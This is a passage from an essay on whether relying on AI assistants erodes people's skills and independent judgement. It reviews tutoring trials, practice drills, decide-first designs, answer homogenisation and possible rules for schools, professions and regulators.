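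**Access.** Otto's notebook works during a power cut, but a chatbot usually depends on a network, a company and often a subscription. According to New Scientist, Clark sees offloading as neither good nor bad in itself, but worries that people are becoming vulnerable to online services failing. An AI would count as part of someone's mind only if it were about as dependable as their memory, perhaps because it ran on their own device, and if they had relied on it for some time. Clark and Chalmers say that a book Otto consulted only once would be a much weaker case. The participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments had used their assistant for only a few minutes, so it's unlikely to have become part of their minds.

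Otto writes his own notebook, whereas a company can change an AI overnight for all its users. Clark and Chalmers, who devised the Otto example, ask whether he would believe an entry someone else had tampered with, but they don't answer. The company's power over the AI is more troubling if the AI is part of a user's mind. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as morally significant as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if a system only supports a person's reasoning, anyone who disrupts it needs a justification in proportion to what they cut off. A user would therefore need some say over updates, and a way to keep what she had built up with the AI if she switched to another.

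Otto doesn't need to check his notebook, because he knows where its entries came from. Margondai and colleagues argue that users shouldn't automatically accept what a language model tells them, because models are overconfident. They think a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". This objection wouldn't apply to a perfectly accurate AI, but its user, or independent experts she relied on, would still have to be able to test its accuracy.

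Even an AI that met all these requirements would differ from Otto's notebook on questions of value. The notebook stores what Otto has already accepted, whereas Ruth's adviser gives her new judgements about what she owes her father. She may not have weighed the reasons for those judgements, even if the adviser counts as part of her mind.

Clark himself doesn't use the theory to excuse every kind of reliance. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a 2025 article in which he applied it to generative AI and called for "extended cognitive hygiene", habits that ensure delegated thinking strengthens a person's own thinking instead of degrading it. His theory is a good reason not to treat every drop in unaided performance as a harm. But it is most convincing for a stable tool that a person has used for years and controls, and few chatbots today fit that description.

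### Which skills matter

If some lost skills matter and others don't, we need a way to tell them apart. A plausible criterion, similar to one that Sharma and colleagues propose, is that a skill matters when a person needs it for at least one of these:

- to perceive her situation accurately
- to judge by her own values
- to act on those judgements
- to cope when the tool fails

She needs a skill, in this sense, if tools and other people can't adequately replace it.

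| Skill | Does losing it matter? |
|---|---|
| Navigating by the stars | Not for a driver, but perhaps for a ship's officer who could lose the satellite signal |
| Reconciling ledgers | For an accountant who has to vouch for the accounts, but not for a shopkeeper who employs one |
| Finding adenomas | For a doctor who does some examinations without AI |
| Basic fractions | For anyone who would otherwise fail to notice that a loan offer needs a second look |
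| Weighing loyalty against happiness | For nearly everyone |

The last condition, applied strictly, would cover almost every skill, because any tool can fail. We therefore have to consider how likely a failure is, how much damage it would do and what else the person could fall back on. A driver whose phone dies can ask a passer-by for directions, but a doctor whose detector breaks down may have nobody to ask. This condition is compatible with the correctness test, because a tool can fail without ever giving a false answer, for instance if the company withdraws it.

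If the tool never failed, the ability to judge by one's own values would probably be the hardest to replace. An AI can give a driver her exact location. It might also identify which choice fits a person's values, but she can only recognise whether it has got those values right if she can still judge for herself.

The criterion leaves out skills that people enjoy for their own sake. Someone who stops carving wood because a machine does it better may still perceive, judge, act and cope well. If carving was important to her, she has lost something valuable, but only she can say how valuable it was.

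It may not matter if one accountant forgets how to reconcile a ledger, but it matters a great deal if they all do. A profession therefore has to keep enough people in practice to cope when the AI fails, even though most of its members could safely lose the skill.

### The worry about paternalism

Applying this criterion to other people means deciding what they need. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* argues that users are often uniquely placed to provide the evidence about whether their reliance extends their thinking, supports it or is a harmful dependency. Someone with dyslexia who drafts every email with AI may have more time and confidence for the work she cares about. A critic who noticed only that she had stopped practising spelling would misunderstand her situation. Critics may also overrate the skills they have themselves. People who write essays for a living, for example,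 are likely to think everyone should be able to write one.

However, users can't always foresee a harm or notice that their preferences have adapted. The argument from adapted preferences is especially easy to abuse, because a critic could use it to dismiss anyone who says she is happy with her AI. It would be safer to use it only alongside other evidence of a loss, such as a test of what the user can do unaided, or what she says after a month without the tool.

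Calling a choice harmful also doesn't give anyone the right to prevent it. A doctor can tell a patient that smoking is bad for him without taking away his cigarettes. Harm to other people can justify rules, but harm only to an informed adult usually justifies no more than telling her about it. Children are different because they can't yet weigh what they would be giving up, and schools already decide which skills they must learn. Even if adults are free to let their arithmetic fade, that doesn't justify letting a ten-year-old never learn it.

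## Measures that keep people practising, judging and disagreeing

An adult may choose to let a skill fade, but many people lose one without deciding to, because asking an assistant for the answer is quicker each time. Most proposed remedies therefore change what the assistant does, or what a school or employer requires, so that people don't have to keep resisting a convenient tool.

| Measure | Loss it addresses | Tested on people? |
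|---|---|---|
| Hints before answers | Skill | Yes, with mixed results |
| Regular practice without AI | Skill | Only indirectly |
| Drills with planted errors | Deference | Proposed for people who supervise AI agents |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Deference | Yes, but mainly on whether people catch wrong answers |
| Questions about values instead of verdicts | Deference | Hardly at all |
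| More varied answers | Homogenisation | Only in part |

### Hints before answers

When a tutor gives a hint instead of the answer, the student still gets to practise. Education researchers call it *instrumental* help-seeking when a student asks for just enough help to carry on, and *executive* help-seeking when she asks for the answer. Tutors can also ask students to explain their reasoning. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which such prompts improved learning moderately.

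In the summer of 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, and Google added Guided Learning to its chatbot Gemini. Both modes ask questions and give hints instead of immediately giving a full answer. That October, *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) noted that nobody had yet evaluated such modes systematically in live classrooms. Both companies have since published their own trials, but there still seem to be no independent ones.

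Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the larger study, a randomised trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning in about half of their lessons for eight weeks, and the rest had ordinary lessons. An outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. The Guided Learning classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49.

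Stronger students gained more. By the trial's estimates, a student who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. Google and Fab AI acknowledge this and say that better AI alone won't fix it.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports weaker early results from more than 300 college students, who prepared for two exams with either study mode or ordinary web resources. Those offered study mode scored about 15 per cent higher in microeconomics. Neuroscience scores showed no clear difference, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time.

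Both trials suggest that a tutoring AI can be better than no AI, but neither had a group that used an ordinary chatbot, so they can't show that withholding answers made the difference. Other encouraging results also lack this comparison. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which physics undergraduates learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. A British trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), compared a supervised AI tutor with human tutors and pre-written hints. The Turkish school trial did include an ordinary chatbot, and its tutor with safeguards avoided the loss but produced no gain over textbooks.

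A chess experiment by Poulidis and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of who controls the help. Some learners received tips only at times set by the system, while others could also ask for help whenever they liked. The first group improved by 64 per cent and the second by 30 per cent, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*. Chess programs have long been stronger than any human player, so bad advice probably doesn't explain the gap. Both groups had AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether the second group would have done better without it.

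Ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning, though. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some could use ChatGPT with no tutoring instructions, and others could use no AI. Immediately afterwards, all took a test without AI. The ChatGPT group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI, which scored 56.3 per cent. A week later, the ChatGPT group was still 3.9 points ahead.

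Most of the students who used AI mainly asked it to explain things. About 9 per cent had it do the work for them. Their first essays got higher marks than those of students without AI, but the essays they wrote unaided a week later did not. Students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison isn't randomised.

The setting probably helped. Performance affected the students' pay, and they had to stay in the room for most of an hour however fast they finished, so they had little to gain from letting the AI write the essay. A student working at home can stop as soon as the essay is done. Giving hints before answers may therefore matter most for people who want to finish quickly, but they are also the most likely to get round the hints.

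*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,490 tutoring chats, some from research datasets and some from real students using educational chatbots. The real students often ignored the chatbot's questions and pursued their own. In one chat, the chatbot kept giving hints until the student demanded the answer, and then gave it. Ignoring a chatbot's question doesn't feel rude the way ignoring a human tutor's would. Neagu and colleagues don't think this is always bad, because a student may have a different goal from the one the designers imagined. For example, a student who only wants to check a formula doesn't need a lesson on where it comes from.

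Furze (2025), in *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode*, pointed out that nothing stopped a frustrated or bored student from switching study mode off. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, students sought direct answers in only 5 per cent of conversations. They worked in pairs on tasks a teacher had set, with the teacher in the room, so the low figure may be due to the teachers as much as the software.

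### Practice without AI, and drills

A simpler measure is for people to work without AI at regular intervals. An accounting firm could have its trainee reconcile one client's ledgers by hand each month. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI for people who supervise AI agents, as well as switching them between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. Di Santi and Florida propose periodic tests without AI, which would also show whether people's skills were declining. Neither paper reports testing its proposal on people, so it is not yet known how much unassisted practice is enough.

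Aviation has long had a similar requirement that American pilots can't carry passengers unless they have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. But the practice has to match the skill that fades. Pilots seem to lose the ability to diagnose failures more than the ability to fly by hand, so a few routine landings won't help them much. Similarly, a programmer who has stopped debugging gains little from writing easy code by hand.

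People do worse work on the days when they practise without AI. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found polyps slightly less often once they no longer had the AI. That difference may be partly chance, but if a hospital scheduled examinations without AI to maintain its doctors' skills, the doctors could miss more polyps in those patients. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this, if the skill carries over to live ones.

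Practice maintains people's ability to do the work, but they may not use that ability when the AI is on. A manager can't tell whether they do by watching them approve correct answers. A drill can test this, with someone planting a known error in the AI's output and recording whether the reviewer catches it. Airports do something like this when they show security staff false images of weapons among real X-rays of luggage.

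Repeating a drill with planted errors can show much more about how carefully a reviewer checks than running it once. Suppose she looks properly at only half of what she approves, and spots any error she looks at. She has an even chance of catching one planted error, but only about a 3 per cent chance of catching all of five (0.5⁵). Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining.

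They also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Staff might then learn to spot the drills without getting any better at reviewing. Whoever plants an error also has to remove it before it hurts anyone. And drills work only where everyone agrees what an error is, so they can't be used for questions like how much Ruth owes her father.

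### Deciding before the AI answers

People who see an AI's answer before forming their own view are more likely to agree with it. *Cognitive forcing* designs are meant to prevent this by making users think at the moment of decision. In one version, users record their own decision before seeing the AI's, and can then revise it. In another, they choose whether to see the AI's answer at all. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest prompting users before they approve something important, for example by asking what evidence would change their minds.

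The best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), compared three forcing designs with simpler ones that showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation. The 199 participants followed wrong suggestions less often under the forcing designs, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the people most inclined to defer may gain least.

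This experiment measured automation bias rather than deference. If the AI is always right, deciding first can't improve a decision and may make it worse, because a nurse who has committed to the wrong dose might defend it. The case for the design then depends on what it does for the user. If Ruth writes down what she thinks she owes her father before she asks the adviser, she has at least weighed the reasons and can see where it disagrees with her. That seems worth a few minutes for a question of value, but not for a drug dose. We don't know whether the habit preserves anyone's judgement over months or years.

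On questions of value, an assistant could also withhold its verdict. If a woman asks whether to leave her partner, it might ask what she would miss, what she would want to tell her children and whether she feels safe. She would then find her own reasons for staying or leaving. But questions can steer too, since asking about the children first gives them more weight. They can also feel evasive to someone who wants a second opinion, and if her partner is violent, gentle questions are the wrong response.

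In its constitution, the governing document for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. In the equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to help users make their own decisions and not to steer users towards an agenda.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests for behaviour of this kind. It scores whether an assistant asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating the user's values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning and keeps social boundaries. Overall, the assistants' support for users' agency was low to moderate. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding value manipulation, which is the dimension most relevant to deference.

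Developers have since replaced those models, and the benchmark doesn't directly test compliance with either company's document. Language models also wrote the users' messages and graded the replies. The scores describe risk factors rather than harm, so someone still has to show that people who use a high-scoring assistant keep more of their judgement.

### More varied answers

A model can become more varied without becoming less accurate when a request has several good answers. Its accuracy depends on how often it gives any good answer, and its variety depends on how evenly it spreads its replies among them. For example, a model asked for a metaphor about time might compare it to a river, a thief or a candle, or produce nonsense. It can use the three comparisons more evenly without producing nonsense more often.

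| | River | Thief | Candle | Nonsense | Chance that two users get the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual setting | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% | 67% |
| Higher temperature | 56% | 19% | 19% | 6% | 39% |
| Good answers equally likely | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1% | 33% |

The middle row shows the easiest method, which is to raise the model's *temperature*, T. A higher temperature makes unlikely output more common by replacing each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T). Here T goes from 1 to 2. (A real model applies this word by word, so the example is simplified.) Two users get the same answer much less often, but the share of nonsense grows sixfold, because a higher temperature makes rare answers more likely whether they are good or bad. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* cites research in which raising the temperature added more incoherence than novelty.

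The bottom row is better on both counts, but developers would have to change how they train the model to get there. If a preference model gave equally good answers equal scores, training would do less to push everyone towards the river. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* traces much of the lost variety to the data developers use in the later stages of training, and concludes that adjusting settings afterwards won't restore it. It mentions early proposals to choose training data for its diversity and to train models to represent a range of viewpoints.

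Somebody then has to decide which differences matter. In the paper's tests, when asked for a love story about a nurse, Claude 3.5 Haiku usually made the nurse a woman in a relationship with a man. Starting the story with a male nurse produced more same-sex couples, but the model still sometimes twisted the plot to make the nurse female. A thousand such stories could differ in every sentence and still share this pattern, so a developer that measured only vocabulary would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

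None of this helps with questions that have one right answer, and it could do harm there. An assistant that offered three views on whether the Earth goes round the Sun would mislead its users. On disputed questions, an assistant could show the strongest case for each of several views, which would also give Mill's townspeople some of the opposition they lack. But users would have more to read, and might settle for whichever view came first.

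Evidence about users is limited. Seeing many AI ideas made groups' ideas more diverse in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, but extra AI ideas made little difference in Doshi and Hauser's. Contractor and Reyes found that essays by students with access to AI were no more alike than essays by students without it. How people use AI suggestions seems to matter at least as much as how many they get.

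Using several models can add only limited variety because their answers are similar. Two employers who ranked applicants with different models would still need to check whether both models misjudged the same people.

### The price of friction

Nearly all these measures make the assistant slower or more demanding, and people tend to rate such assistants lower. Claude's users gave higher-than-average approval to conversations that risked disempowering them. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025), instructors tried two chatbots that advised them on teaching, one that asked questions and one that gave long answers. They said they learned more from the one that asked questions, but only 39 per cent preferred the version they said had taught them more.

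A firm that adds friction when its competitors don't may therefore lose users to them. The risk varies, because people can like a demanding tool. Students who tried *HelpCoach* (2026), which coaches people in how to ask an AI for help, valued getting unstuck without being handed the answer. But on questionnaires about how well they managed their own learning, they improved no more than a comparison group. So users' liking a demanding tool is no better evidence of whether it helps them than their disliking it.

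Firms could get round this problem by letting people choose limits on AI help in advance. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that learners in the chess experiment who could get help on demand knew they were relying on it too much, yet used it more and more. People like that might welcome a lock that they couldn't undo when tempted. It would respect their judgement about what they want to learn, and the firm would lose little goodwill. A study mode that students can leave with one click doesn't provide such a lock. Nobody seems to have tested one on a chatbot, and a determined student could always switch to another chatbot.

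OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked. That would reach people who never open a settings menu, but it could also irritate adults who only want an answer, unless the model can tell them apart from learners.

### Who could require them

Voluntary design changes are the fastest measure, since a developer can change a default for millions of people in a day, but they are also the easiest to reverse when a rival grows. Better measurement might help them last. OpenAI is studying nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 in Estonia over several months, and plans to track persistence and motivation as well as test scores. A result unfavourable to the company would be especially informative, if OpenAI published it.

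Schools have the strongest case for making rules. Their pupils are mostly children, so paternalism is less of a worry, and teachers can set tasks and hold exams without AI. Competition between chatbots also matters less because the teacher picks the tool. A school could lock its pupils into a study mode during lessons. It can't do much about phones at home, but an exam without AI gives pupils a reason to practise there. These measures take teachers' time and may require equipment. Even in the Sierra Leone trial, every teacher needed five to six hours of training, and the classes needed tablets or computers.

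Professional bodies have a different justification, because clients and patients bear the loss when a whole profession forgets how to work unaided. These bodies already decide what a doctor or an accountant must be able to do, so they could require some unaided practice or an occasional test. They could also insist that reviewers have enough time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that organisations undermine oversight when they reward staff for how much they approve. A rule requiring careful review would mostly produce paperwork if those rewards stayed in place.

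Regulation has the widest reach of these measures but is the least suited to handling details. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are making some practices legal requirements. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be overseen by people who can interpret and override the output and stay alert to automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks set out what an overseer must be able to do, with little attention to whether anyone can keep doing it.

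A law requiring every chatbot to give hints first would be hard to defend because it would burden adults who have good reasons to want an answer. The proposal to cap the accuracy of AI advice would burden them even more. A more modest law could require developers who sell to schools to publish the results of tests that pupils take without the product. Developers would still decide how to design the product and schools would still decide whether to use it, but both would see how well pupils do without it, which practice grades and user ratings don't measure.
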